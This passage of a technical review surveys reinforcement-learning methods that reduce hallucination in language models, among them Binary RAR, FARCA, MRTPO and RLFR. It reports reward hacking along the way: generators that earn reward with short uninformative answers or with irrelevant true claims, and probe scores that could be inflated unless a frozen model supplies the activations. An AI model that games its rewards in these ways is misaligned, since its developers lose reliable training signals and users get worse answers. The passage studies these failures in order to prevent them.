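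| Training | Wrong claims in long answers (%) | Wrong short answers (%) | AlpacaEval | Average of ten skill tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| DPO | 53.4 | 57.2 | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| GRPO, VeriScore reward | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| GRPO, Binary RAR | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 66.2 | 68.7 | 41.7 | 58.7 |
| GRPO, VeriScore reward | 46.9 | 62.2 | 38.4 | 57.5 |
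| GRPO, Binary RAR | 37.7 | 41.9 | 43.0 | 58.2 |

On long answers from the 8B model, Binary RAR is only 3 points better than the VeriScore reward, but it avoids the large drop on AlpacaEval. Its biographies went from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all the claims that disappeared were false.

The gain on short questions comes from answering "I don't know", which contradicts nothing and so earns the full reward. The trained 8B model declined to answer 55.2% of PopQA's questions about obscure facts. It got 40.2% of the rest right, compared with 22.3% of the questions the original model attempted. When the researchers prompted it to guess, its accuracy was the same as before training, so training hadn't removed the knowledge.

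The method can still be exploited, because an answer that makes almost no claims nearly always passes. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right and errors are independent, an answer with five claims passes 77% of the time and one with twenty passes 36% of the time. Training therefore favours short answers, and only the KL term counteracts this. In one experiment with $\beta = 0.001$, the generator learned to get the reward by giving brief, uninformative answers. Raising $\beta$ to 0.003 prevented this. The researchers also stopped training whenever the score on a skill test fell by more than 10%, which partly explains why the generator kept its skills.

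A yes-or-no reward isn't enough by itself to preserve answer quality. Quality still suffered when the researchers made VeriScore a yes-or-no reward with a threshold of 0.5. They credit the combination of a binary score and a judgement of the whole answer for preserving quality.

### A graded reward that checks relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a project at Meta first released in August 2025, keep the graded reward and try to close its loopholes. The generator, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reasons in writing before it answers. If VeriScore finds $T$ claims in the answer and web searches support $F$ of them, the reward is

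$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda\log(1+F) + \mu\,R_{\text{rel}}$$

The first term is close to the share of correct claims, and the second rewards detail. $R_{\text{rel}}$ is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. This last term is necessary because an answer can be correct and detailed but mostly off topic. Under an early version of the reward, when asked about Leon Wildes, the generator wrote that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

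To make this practical, Chen and colleagues rewrote VeriScore so that it checks an answer in under five seconds instead of two minutes. They first fine-tuned the model on its own most accurate answers, then trained it with a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

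| Reward | Correct claims (%) | Correct claims per answer | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| Precision only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1 | 32.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0 | 44.2 | 45.7 |

The second and third rewards produce the best factuality scores but the least useful answers. With the relevance term, the generator made 23% more correct claims than the original model. Judging by GPT-4o's verdicts, users would presumably still prefer its answers. DPO on answers from the fine-tuned model reached almost the same share of correct claims, 67.8%, but its win rate was only 37.8%.

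An independent test by Amatya and colleagues was less favourable. They trained with the method for 400 steps, about a tenth of the original amount, and changed only a small set of added weights. The share of correct claims rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on general questions, but the number of correct claims fell. With so little training, these results are weak evidence about the full method. Their more worrying finding is that the reward still rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims, because the relevance term was too weak to offset them. They also had two annotators check VeriScore's verdicts. Where the annotators agreed with each other, VeriScore was right on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so a good part of the penalty in such training falls on true statements.

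### Other tests of the yes-or-no reward

Two later studies cast doubt on whether one verdict per answer is the safer choice. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, gave a reward of 1 only if every sentence in the answer was supported. They measured omissions by checking the answers against a list of points a good answer should cover.

| Model and reward | Fully supported answers (%) | Listed points covered (%) | Claims per answer |
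|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 21.4 | 45.9 | 16.0 |
| All or nothing | 41.2 | 33.4 | 11.7 |
| Support, coverage and relevance | 27.3 | 49.9 | 24.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, untrained | 20.6 | 36.4 | 19.4 |
| All or nothing | 51.2 | 16.3 | 8.6 |
| Support, coverage and relevance | 38.2 | 46.1 | 17.8 |

The all-or-nothing reward roughly doubled the share of fully supported answers, but the answers covered less. It also cut Qwen3-4B's win rate in creative writing from 20.8% to 10.8%, although the training didn't involve fiction. Adding credit for coverage to the reward lost much of the gain in support but produced fuller answers than the original model's. The second figure in each row is a score that counts required points first, so it isn't a simple percentage of all points.

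Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, trained four models separately with Binary RAR and a VeriScore reward as baselines for their own method. Their score combined the share and the number of correct claims. The scores for the two rewards were within 0.7 points of each other on every model. On Qwen3-8B, neither reward changed the score much, from 65.6 before training to 65.8 with Binary RAR and 65.2 with VeriScore. On Llama-3.1-8B, both raised it from 61.5 to about 68. These results suggest that the choice of model can matter more than the choice between a binary and a graded reward, although researchers don't always tune baselines as carefully as their own method.

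### Why the experiments disagree

In BALTO's experiments, the yes-or-no reward usually did worse than the graded one. After training with the yes-or-no reward, fewer than a quarter of the 4B model's answers stayed as detailed as before on RAGTruth and FinLLM-Eval, though nearly all did on ConFiQA. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, the yes-or-no reward did better on the same base models. Several differences could explain this.

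| | BALTO's yes-or-no baseline | Binary RAR | *Learning to Reason for Factuality* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents for the generator | yes | no | no |
| Claim without evidence | counts as wrong | accepted | counts as wrong |
| Answer with no claims | full reward | full reward | no credit for precision or detail |
| KL term in the training objective | none in the published formula | yes | yes |
| Main measure | answers with no wrong claim | share of claims that are wrong | share of claims that are correct |

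The KL term is probably the most important difference. Binary RAR needs it to keep answers from shrinking, and the formula that Li and colleagues give for GRPO doesn't have one, so their baseline may have collapsed for the reason already seen in the $\beta$ experiment. The baseline also had a stricter discriminator. If twenty true claims are checked separately, with a 2% chance of a false alarm on each, a flawless answer has only a 67% chance of getting its reward. Binary RAR penalises only contradictions, so it produces fewer false alarms but ignores inventions that the web pages don't mention.

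How the methods compare also depends on the measure. Most of Binary RAR's biographies would presumably score zero under BALTO's definition of informativeness, because they contain fewer claims than the originals, even though most of the missing claims were false. The preference test avoids this problem, and in that test BALTO's yes-or-no baseline came close to BALTO on the 8B model.

Comparisons within a single study are therefore more reliable. BALTO's ablations, which hold the discriminator and the training method fixed, are good evidence for penalising the smallest wrong span and balancing the credit. Nobody has directly compared token rewards with a yes-or-no reward that has a well-chosen KL term, so we don't know whether token rewards would do better. BALTO also needs documents for every question. Li and colleagues suggest retrieving evidence for each claim where there are none, but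 haven't tested this.

The two approaches would be easy to combine. When Binary RAR's discriminator gives a 0, it already has to state the contradiction, for example that the answer gives 2022 and the document gives 2023. Having it also copy out the wrong words would add little work, according to BALTO's timing test. Min and colleagues suggest that a small detector like TokenHD could also supply such labels. Training could then penalize only the words that contradict the evidence, with a KL term to keep the generator's answers from getting shorter.

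## FARCA: labelling facts inside reasoning and weighting doubtful labels

BALTO and Binary RAR label the answer that a user sees. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often train them with a reward that depends only on whether the final answer is right. A model can earn this reward even if its reasoning contains false statements. Suppose the question is whether Ada Lovelace married before she turned 21, and the generator reasons, "Ada Lovelace was born in London in 1816 and married William King in 1835, so she was under 21." The birth year is wrong but the answer is right, so GRPO makes the whole sentence more likely, including "1816".

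In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on questions about news articles. The article supported the model's answer in 67% of cases, but all the key reasoning steps in only 39%. When they trained the model with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers, its answers became more faithful but its reasoning became less faithful.

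There is also evidence that such training makes models less truthful in general. In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, its counterpart trained to reason. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, V3 gave truthful answers 53% of the time and R1 45%. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *FARCA*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on mathematics problems alone, and its TruthfulQA score fell from 30% to 18%.

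### Verdicts on reasoning steps

Three earlier methods check the reasoning as well as the answer. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) splits the reasoning into claims, checks each against a knowledge base, and adds the share of supported claims to the reward. The reward also includes 2 points for a right answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Every token still gets the same advantage. On 300 hard factual questions from SimpleQA, KnowRL reduced the wrong answers of a 7-billion-parameter model from 78.0% to 57.7%. The share of right answers stayed at about 1.7%, so the model had learned to decline more often. Training without the reward for supported claims gave 60.7% wrong answers, so that reward contributed little to the reduction.

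FSPO, Li and Ng's method and one of the baselines in BALTO's experiments, labels each sentence of the reasoning as supported, contradicted or neutral. If the answer's advantage is $A$, a supported sentence gets $+|A|$ and a contradicted one gets $-|A|$, whether or not the final answer was right. Neutral sentences keep $A$. One wrong label can therefore reverse the training signal for a whole sentence.

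*FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the verdicts as a filter, which can remove a signal but not reverse it. (Nie and colleagues gave a different method the same name.) With the best setting, training reinforces only the supported steps of successful answers and penalises only the unsupported steps of failed ones. A step counts as supported only if it uses evidence that the question requires, so a true but irrelevant remark does not count.

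FaithRL also bases its answer rewards on how often the model was right and wrong before training. If the model began with 54% right and 33% wrong answers, the reward is 0.33 for a right answer, −0.54 for a wrong one, and 0 for declining an answerable question. Answering is then worthwhile only if the model is at least 62% likely to be right. On three sets of questions that require several documents, Qwen2.5-7B gave 14.4% wrong answers after ordinary GRPO and 7.3% after FaithRL, with almost the same share of right answers. Most of the improvement came from the answer rewards, which reduced wrong answers to 8.8% without the filter. In the same tests, FSPO and KnowRL led to more wrong answers than GRPO, at 18.3% and 20.1%.

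### How FARCA labels a claim

Xie and colleagues, who released FARCA in August 2026, suspected that giving a whole step one verdict was too coarse. In a pilot study, they examined the reasoning that a 7-billion-parameter model wrote for 100 questions. Single steps often contained both true and false claims, as the Lovelace sentence does. Giving all the claims in a step the same signal wrongly rewarded or penalised many of them.

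FARCA therefore labels each claim separately, and also estimates how far to trust the label:

1. The generator writes six answers to a question, each with its reasoning.
2. GPT-4o splits the reasoning into claims and copies the words that express each one. A program finds the matching tokens, which succeeds for about 98% of claims.
3. A verifier, HHEM-2.1-Open, compares each claim with passages from Wikipedia. The program converts its score to a number $r$ between −1 (unsupported) and 1 (supported).
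4. The program removes the evidence sentence most similar to the claim, and the verifier scores the claim again. The size of the change in $r$ is $\Delta$.
5. The program turns this change into a reliability weight:

$$w = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta - 0.16}{0.2}\right)$$

The constant 0.16 is the median change in a sample of the training data. A verdict that depends heavily on the removed sentence gets a weight near 1. If the verdict hardly changes, Xie and colleagues suspect that the verifier relied on something else, such as how plausible the claim sounded.

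The average of $w\,r$ over the claims becomes part of the answer's reward, together with points for a correct answer and the right format. GRPO computes the answer's advantage $A$ from these rewards. For the tokens of each claim, FARCA then replaces $A$ with

$$\bar A = (1-w)\,A + w\,r\,|A|$$

Tokens that belong to several claims get the average of their values, and tokens outside any claim keep $A$.

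Suppose a well-supported claim, with $r = 0.8$, appears in an answer that turned out wrong, with $A = -1$. If $w = 0.9$, the blended advantage is $-0.1 + 0.72 = +0.62$, so training reinforces the claim even though the answer failed. If $w = 0.2$, it is $-0.8 + 0.16 = -0.64$, so the claim receives most of the answer's penalty. Training reinforces this claim when $w$ is above about 0.56. The second case is more cautious than FARCA can be with these constants, because $w$ never falls below 0.31.

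The table shows the opposite case, where the Lovelace reasoning is part of a successful answer. It assumes $A = 1$ for every method, $w = 0.9$ for every claim, and scores of 0.8 for the true claims and −0.8 for the false one.

| Words | GRPO | FSPO | FaithRL | FARCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace was born in London | +1 | −1 | 0 | +0.82 |
| in 1816 | +1 | −1 | 0 | −0.62 |
| and | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
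| married William King in 1835 | +1 | −1 | 0 | +0.82 |

FARCA is the only one of the four that separates the wrong year from the true statements around it. But it gives the word "and" a larger reward than the true claims. Since $r$ lies between −1 and 1, the blended advantage cannot exceed $A$ in magnitude, so a verdict can weaken or reverse the signal but not strengthen it. During training, verdicts reversed the signal for about 11% of the claims.

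FARCA also labels every word that GPT-4o copies for a claim. If the claim is false, these may include harmless words that BALTO would not label as unsupported.

### Factual accuracy and mathematics

Xie and colleagues trained two 3-billion-parameter models on 2,000 factual questions and about 8,500 mathematics problems. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The factual average covers SimpleQA, TruthfulQA, HalluQA (a Chinese test) and HaluEval-QA, which tests whether a model can tell correct answers from false ones.

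| Training | TruthfulQA | Factual average | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4 | 17.9 | 32.2 | 66.0 |
| GRPO, mathematics only | 18.1 | 9.7 | 54.8 | 77.2 |
| GRPO, all the data | 42.6 | 23.2 | 53.2 | 75.8 |
| KnowRL | 42.0 | 22.7 | 51.8 | 75.6 |
| FSPO | 35.5 | 20.0 | 36.2 | 72.1 |
| FaithRL | 43.3 | 23.6 | 53.8 | 76.1 |
| FARCA | 45.4 | 25.4 | 63.2 | 84.5 |

FARCA scores highest on every test, but most of the factual improvement comes from ordinary GRPO on the same data. GRPO raises the average by 5.3 points without checking any reasoning, and FARCA adds about 2 more. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, FARCA scores about 2.5 points higher than GRPO.

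Removing parts of the method had modest effects. The factual average fell from 25.4 to 24.4 when all the claims in a sentence shared one blended advantage, and also when every label had a weight of 1. Replacing the graded scores with yes-or-no verdicts lowered it to 24.9. Xie and colleagues give no margins of error for these differences, so it's hard to tell how much of each is due to chance.

The improvement in mathematics is larger and harder to explain. FARCA uses ordinary GRPO on the mathematics problems and changes only the training on factual questions, yet its MATH-500 score is 10 points higher than that of GRPO on the same data. It also beats GRPO trained on mathematics alone. The three reduced versions of FARCA still scored between 61.0 and 62.8, so neither precise labels nor reliability weights explain most of the gain. FARCA did better on AIME, a difficult competition, too, but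 only by one or two problems out of 30 each year.

### Whether a verdict that depends on evidence is right

The reliability weight assumes that a verdict is more likely to be correct if it changes when the key evidence disappears. Xie and colleagues tested this by comparing three verifiers with human judgements on their pilot data. For each verifier, they divided the verdicts into four groups by the size of $\Delta$, and accuracy rose from each group to the next. This is good evidence that the weight carries some information, but it could still mislead in several situations:

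- If two sentences in the evidence both give 1815 as the birth year, removing one leaves the verdict unchanged. The claim gets a low weight even though the evidence supports it twice.
- A verifier may wrongly accept "born in 1816" because the evidence contains a nearly identical sentence about 1815. Its score would probably drop once that sentence was gone, so the mistaken verdict would get a high weight.
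- If the generator invents a fact that the evidence never mentions, the score is low both before and after the removal. The correct verdict then gets the minimum weight of 0.31.

The last case is probably the most serious, because with $A = 1$ and $r = -0.9$ the invented fact still receives an advantage of +0.41, so training reinforces it. A contradicted claim could have the same problem. If the verifier measures only support, "born in 1816" may score equally low with or without the sentence about 1815. FARCA would then give more weight to labels that accept a claim than to labels that reject one.

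This could also explain part of the pilot result. VeriScore was far more reliable when it accepted a claim than when it rejected one. If FARCA's verifiers are similar, and most of the verdicts with a large $\Delta$ are acceptances, accuracy would rise with $\Delta$ for that reason alone. Measuring accuracy separately for accepted and rejected claims would show whether the weight adds anything beyond this. Even if it doesn't, trusting rejections less might help by protecting true statements from false alarms, though it would also let more invented ones through.

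### A discriminator trained alongside the reasoner

Process supervision, which judges each step of the reasoning, developed mainly in mathematics. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on people's verdicts about individual steps. Such labels are expensive, so later researchers looked for automatic ones. Math-Shepherd (2023) rates a step by how often a model that continues from it reaches the right answer. A false step can therefore score well if the model tends to get the right answer anyway, a weakness shared by rewards for the final answer. Other researchers ask a language model to judge each step, which is cheap but less consistent.

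A fixed judge can also become outdated as the generator changes. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025) therefore train the judge and the generator together in *Generative Adversarial Reasoner*. A program cuts the generator's reasoning into slices, usually up to about 320 tokens long, and the judge, called the discriminator, decides whether each slice is sound. In one example, the generator concludes that every multiple of 4 is the difference of two positive squares. The discriminator rejects the slice because 4 itself is a counterexample.

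The generator's reward is 1 for a correct final answer plus the share of its slices that the discriminator accepts. The discriminator is first fine-tuned on verdicts from o4-mini, then receives two rewards. One is for telling the generator's slices from slices of reference solutions, and the other is for verdicts that match whether the final answer was correct. In Hallucination Self-Play, by contrast, the generator learned to write errors that its discriminator would miss.

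The table shows the effect on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The scores are averages over 30 evaluations.

| Training | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 38.0 |
| GRPO, reward for the answer only | 56.3 | 40.7 |
| With an untrained discriminator | 56.7 | 40.4 |
| With a fine-tuned but fixed discriminator | 58.6 | 42.0 |
| With a discriminator trained alongside | 61.3 | 44.3 |

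On the 2024 problems, fine-tuning the discriminator contributed about as much to the improvement over answer-only GRPO as then training it alongside the generator. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 43.7% to 53.7%. Training took 19 hours, compared with 16 for ordinary GRPO. The researchers limited the extra time by cutting off each of the discriminator's responses after 128 tokens.

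The slices give the discriminator a manageable amount to read, but they don't give each slice its own training signal. The program averages the verdicts into one reward, so a faulty slice lowers the advantage of every token, as in KnowRL.

The discriminator's own rewards could also train it to judge reasoning wrongly. When the final answer is correct, it earns more by accepting every slice, including any that contain false statements. This may do little harm in mathematics, where a false step usually leads to a wrong answer, but reasoning about a factual question can include false statements and still reach the right answer, as the Lovelace example shows. The reward for recognising reference solutions may favour reasoning that merely resembles them. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues used this reward to make a model imitate Gemini's style of reasoning. Human experts could tell the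 model's reasoning from Gemini's 82% of the time before the training and 56% afterwards, where guessing would give 50%.

### Finding the responsible tokens by replay

MRTPO, released in October 2026 with *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), finds which tokens a reward concerns without a discriminator to mark them. It does this by removing information from the generator's input, whereas FARCA removes evidence from the verifier's input to find out how far to trust a verdict. MRTPO is for training with several rewards at once, such as whether a database query runs and whether it returns the right result.

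After the generator has written an answer, a program feeds the answer back to it under two prompts. Both contain the information that the verifiers use, such as a reference query or an error message, but one leaves out the information behind a particular reward. The generator writes nothing new. At each position $t$, the program compares the two sets of probabilities for the next token and computes a distance $q_t$ between 0 (identical) and 1. A large distance means that the missing information matters at that point. The reward's advantage $A$ is then redistributed as

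$$A_t = A\left[(1-\beta) + \beta\,\frac{q_t}{\bar q}\right]$$

where $\bar q$ is the average distance over the answer and $\beta$ is 0.5.

Suppose the verifier has Lovelace's correct birth year, 1815, and gives each word of the original fourteen-word sentence an advantage of −1. If "1816" accounts for 40% of the total distance, its advantage becomes −3.3 and the other words average −0.82. The total stays at −14, but much more of the penalty falls on the error.

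Zhai and colleagues compared MRTPO with GDPO, which calculates the same advantage for each reward but spreads it evenly over the answer. On database queries, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 73.2% with MRTPO and 71.6% with GDPO. When they shuffled MRTPO's weights among the tokens of each answer, the score fell to 71.0%, so the gain depends on choosing the right tokens. MRTPO's lead over GDPO was larger on a test of new kinds of instructions, at 2.4 and 3.2 points for two models trained on prompts with 5 to 13 requirements each. The replays made each training step 10% to 20% slower.

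MRTPO can also handle some omissions, which labels on existing words cannot. When an answer lacked the quotation marks the prompt required, the distance was concentrated at the first token, where the opening mark should have been.

However, MRTPO never reverses the sign of a token's advantage and always keeps at least half of its size. It would therefore still penalise a true statement in an answer that fails a factual check, whereas FARCA can reward that statement. Zhai and colleagues tested MRTPO on database queries, instructions and calls to software tools, but not on factual claims. To use it for factual claims, a developer would have to state the relevant evidence in the prompt, and would probably need a separate replay for each claim to keep their signals apart.

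## RLFR: labels read from the model's own activations

RLFR (reinforcement learning from feature rewards) uses probes both to find doubtful claims and to reward the generator for correcting them. Once trained, a probe needs only a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text, and not the document and second model that FARCA uses to check each claim. It can flag a wrong name before the sentence ends. Activations also give it information beyond the words themselves, which are all that detectors such as TokenHD and Hallucination Self-Play's discriminator receive.

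### How a probe scores a token

The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the hidden state $h_i$ of token $i$ by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability that the token is part of a hallucination:

$$p_i = \sigma(w^\top h_i + b)$$

The generator already computes $h_i$, so the score takes almost no extra computation. TOPL's yes/no head works in the same way, but an ordinary linear probe leaves the generator unchanged, and developers keep the probe after training. The scores also stay out of the generated text, whereas Self-RAG's generator has to write its labels as tokens.

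In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on long answers. They asked several models for as many specific details as possible on topics such as biology, court cases and famous people. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, then picked out the entities in each answer (mainly names, dates, places and citations) and labelled each one supported, unsupported or lacking enough information. The researchers counted the last two as hallucinated.

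An entity is already a run of tokens in the answer, so labelling entities avoids most of the difficulty of mapping a verdict on a claim to specific tokens. But some errors are in the relation between entities, as when an answer says that Ada Lovelace married Charles Babbage. Both people are real, and only the marriage is false. In such cases the annotator sometimes marked a whole phrase.

The labels are noisy. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. When Obeso and colleagues inserted errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the annotator that produced the labels found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

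### A loss for spans that contain one wrong word

A marked span is often longer than the error. In "born in 1816", only the year is wrong, but every token gets the label "hallucinated". Obeso and colleagues therefore combine two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\omega)\sum_i c_i\,\mathrm{BCE}(y_i, p_i) \;+\; \omega \sum_s \mathrm{BCE}\big(y_s,\ \max_{i \in s} p_i\big)$$

BCE is the binary cross-entropy used in TOPL, except that a label of 1 now means "hallucinated". The first sum covers all tokens, and the weight $c_i$ is 10 inside an entity and 1 elsewhere. The second sum covers the marked spans and uses only the highest score in each.

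Suppose the probe gives "born" and "in" a score of 0.1 each and "1816" a score of 0.9. Before weighting, the first sum adds a loss of 2.3 for each of the two harmless words and 0.1 for the year, so it pushes the probe to flag "born" and "in" as well. The second sum adds only 0.1 for the whole span, because one high score is enough. In a supported span, the highest score has to be low, so every token's score does too. During training, $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1, so the probe first learns from every token, then increasingly from the most informative one.

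The table gives the AUC on text from Llama-3.3-70B. Token entropy measures how evenly the generator spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Semantic entropy measures how much several sampled answers differ in meaning. The last row adds LoRA adapters, which change the model's layers below the probe.

| Method | Long factual answers | Medical answers | Trivia | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
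| Token entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Probe with LoRA | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The probes' training data did not include the medical answers or the mathematics. For Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained only on short trivia answers had an AUC about 0.10 lower on long text than probes trained on long answers.

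An AUC of 0.90 is still not enough for dependable labels. At a threshold that flags 10% of the correct entities, the better probe catches 72% of the hallucinated ones. Obeso and colleagues also used probe scores to stop Llama-3.3-70B from answering short factual questions when it was likely to be wrong. The remaining answers were more accurate, but reducing errors meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers.

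A probe that reads one model's activations also works on text generated by another model, usually with an AUC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on its own model's text. This suggests that the probes mostly detect errors that any capable model can find by reading the text, and rely less on information found only in the generator's activations about when it was guessing. Developers can also reuse expensive labels for other models.

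The LoRA version changes the generator, and Obeso and colleagues report anecdotally that some lightly constrained versions admitted uncertainty more often, which resembles the effect TOPL is designed to produce. They add a KL term to keep the generator's behaviour stable. With a suitable weight on that term, the smaller Llama-3.1-8B kept an AUC of 0.89, and a judge model chose its answers over the original model's 52.8% of the time.

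### The first token of an error

Entropy does badly on long answers partly because most tokens in a wrong span don't look uncertain. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, measured this on RAGTruth's human-marked spans, which were typically six to eight tokens long. They recomputed the output probabilities of three Llama 2 models and Mistral-7B, then tested how well several uncertainty measures separated hallucinated tokens from the rest. The best measures had an AUC close to 0.8 for the first token of a span, but only slightly above 0.5, the level of guessing, for later tokens.

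The likely reason is that the first token largely determines what follows. If a generator begins an invented surname with "Kn", "ight" may follow with near certainty, because the uncertainty was in choosing "Kn". Snel and Oh expect hidden states to show the same pattern, but they tested only output probabilities. They also found that the signal from the first token varied widely between answers.

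Their result supports scoring a span by its highest-scoring token, since an average would dilute one strong signal with several weak ones. The strongest signal need not come first, though, since a span such as "born in 1816" opens with harmless words. The result also raises a question about methods such as BALTO, which penalise every token of a wrong span equally. If the first token largely determines the others, the generator may learn little from the later penalties.

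### Four probes and a choice

Prasad, Watts and colleagues applied RLFR to Gemma-3-12B, a Google model with public weights, in *Features as Rewards* (February 2026). Their four probes are small networks, more complex than a single weighted sum, that take hidden states from one or two of Gemma's middle layers.

| Probe | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Localization | Whether a token belongs to the same claim as the token before it |
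| Classification | Whether a claim is hallucinated |
| Correction | Whether a correction fixes the error without adding another |
| Retraction | Whether a retraction withdraws the right part of the claim |

Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the labels. It extracted about five million names, dates and other checkable claims from Gemma's answers to questions from Obeso and colleagues, then checked each claim twice with web search. About 65% of the claims were supported and 23% were unsupported. The rest lacked enough evidence or received conflicting verdicts.

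Prasad and colleagues then told the original Gemma which claims were suspect and asked it to maintain, retract or correct each one. It tried to correct 48% of the unsupported claims, maintained 39% and retracted 13%. Gemini judged only 15% of the corrections successful, compared with 69% of the retractions, so telling Gemma where an error might be rarely enabled it to supply the right fact. The team trained the two reward probes on Gemini's verdicts.

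Each step of reinforcement learning then runs as follows.

1. Gemma writes long answers to a batch of questions.
2. The localization probe divides each answer into claims, and the classification probe flags those it considers at least 70% likely to be hallucinated.
3. For each flagged claim, Gemma writes 32 short replies in a separate context. Each reply chooses to maintain, retract or correct the claim and gives the wording.
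4. The original Gemma, acting as a judge, checks that each reply is readable, specific and consistent with the chosen action.
5. The correction or retraction probe scores the replies that pass, and the update makes the better replies in each group more likely.

An unreadable reply earns −0.2 and a vague one earns 0. If $q$ is the probe's score for an acceptable reply, the rewards are

$$r_{\text{correct}} = q, \qquad r_{\text{retract}} = 0.65\,(q - \lambda)$$

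with $q$ in the first formula and $q-\lambda$ in the second kept between 0.1 and 0.95. A correction that is insufficiently specific can earn no more than 0.65. Retractions are easier to write, so without the lower reward Gemma could learn to retract everything. The program raises $\lambda$ when retractions exceed 40% of the valid replies, and lowers it when they fall below.

Suppose the claim is that Ada Lovelace was born in 1816. A reply that corrects the year to 1815 might score 0.9 and earn a reward of 0.9, while a wrong correction to 1817 might score 0.2. A reply that withdraws the year might also score 0.9, but with $\lambda = 0.1$ it earns only 0.52. If the correction probe's scores match the true chance of success, Gemma gains more by naming a new year than by withdrawing the old one only when the new year is at least 52% likely to be right.

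The published rules contain no reward for maintaining a claim. The original Gemma maintained 37% of the true claims that the probes wrongly flagged. The trained Gemma had learned to change any flagged claim, so it maintained almost none of them.

The earlier reinforcement learning methods BALTO and RLFH attach rewards to tokens in the answer itself. RLFR instead rewards the reply about the claim, which averages about 180 tokens. It therefore does not penalise the original error directly, and any improvement in Gemma's first drafts is a side effect of training it to make corrections.

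### Why a frozen copy supplies the activations

During training, the probes take their activations from a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes text written by the model being trained. If they used the trained model's own activations, training could raise the score by altering those activations without improving the text. With a frozen copy, the score can change only if the text changes.

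This removes one route to a false reward, but the generator could still learn wording that the probe overrates. The readability and specificity checks and a KL term are there partly to prevent this, although the researchers periodically reset the KL term's reference model to the current one.

After Gemma is trained, the probes run on its own activations. When the classification probe flags a claim, Gemma writes 32 replies, a vote decides which action to take, and the program keeps the highest-scoring reply for that action. The program can insert this reply directly after the claim, and Gemma continues from there. In one example, Gemma wrote that Babe Ruth had won 12 World Series titles, then immediately corrected the number to seven.

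### What makes up the 58%

On 999 test questions, the complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. The counts below are averages over three runs, and the contributions are shares of the original total.

| Stage | Unsupported claims per answer | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | – |
| Trained Gemma, no corrections inserted | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained Gemma, corrections left in the text | 9.6 | 35% |
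| After subtracting the claims that the corrections resolve | 7.4 | 13% |

Only the 10% comes from the retrained model alone. The largest part comes from leaving corrections in the text, which changes what Gemma writes next. Gemma no longer builds on the corrected error, and having its own corrections in the context may also make it more careful. The final 13% is a net figure, because corrections and retractions resolved about 3.1 false claims per answer, but Gemma also changed about 0.9 true claims that the probes had flagged by mistake. The reader still sees each resolved error, followed by its correction.

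The untrained Gemma with the same monitor and inserted corrections already achieves a reduction of about 31%. Most of that is the effect on later text, which is 24.9% according to *Features as Rewards*, a summary from Goodfire, the company where Prasad and colleagues work. The trained model without inserted corrections also reaches 31%, counting the claims that its separate corrections resolve. The 58% reduction therefore depends on both the monitor and the training.

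Choosing among 32 replies adds little once the model has been trained. With a single reply per flag, the reduction is still about 57%, based on the published counts. Training had already raised the share of flagged errors fixed or properly retracted by a single reply from 17% to 52%.

Most of the errors that remain are ones the monitor missed or Gemma handled badly. With corrections inserted, the monitor's precision was 0.85 and its recall 0.56. Of the errors the monitor caught, Gemma fixed 22%, retracted 36% and mishandled 42%. Gemma therefore successfully corrected or retracted about a third of the false claims in the text. The classification probe had an AUC of 0.94 in validation, but that test used claims that Gemini had already separated out. In use, the localization probe has to find the claims first, so the system is less reliable than that AUC suggests.

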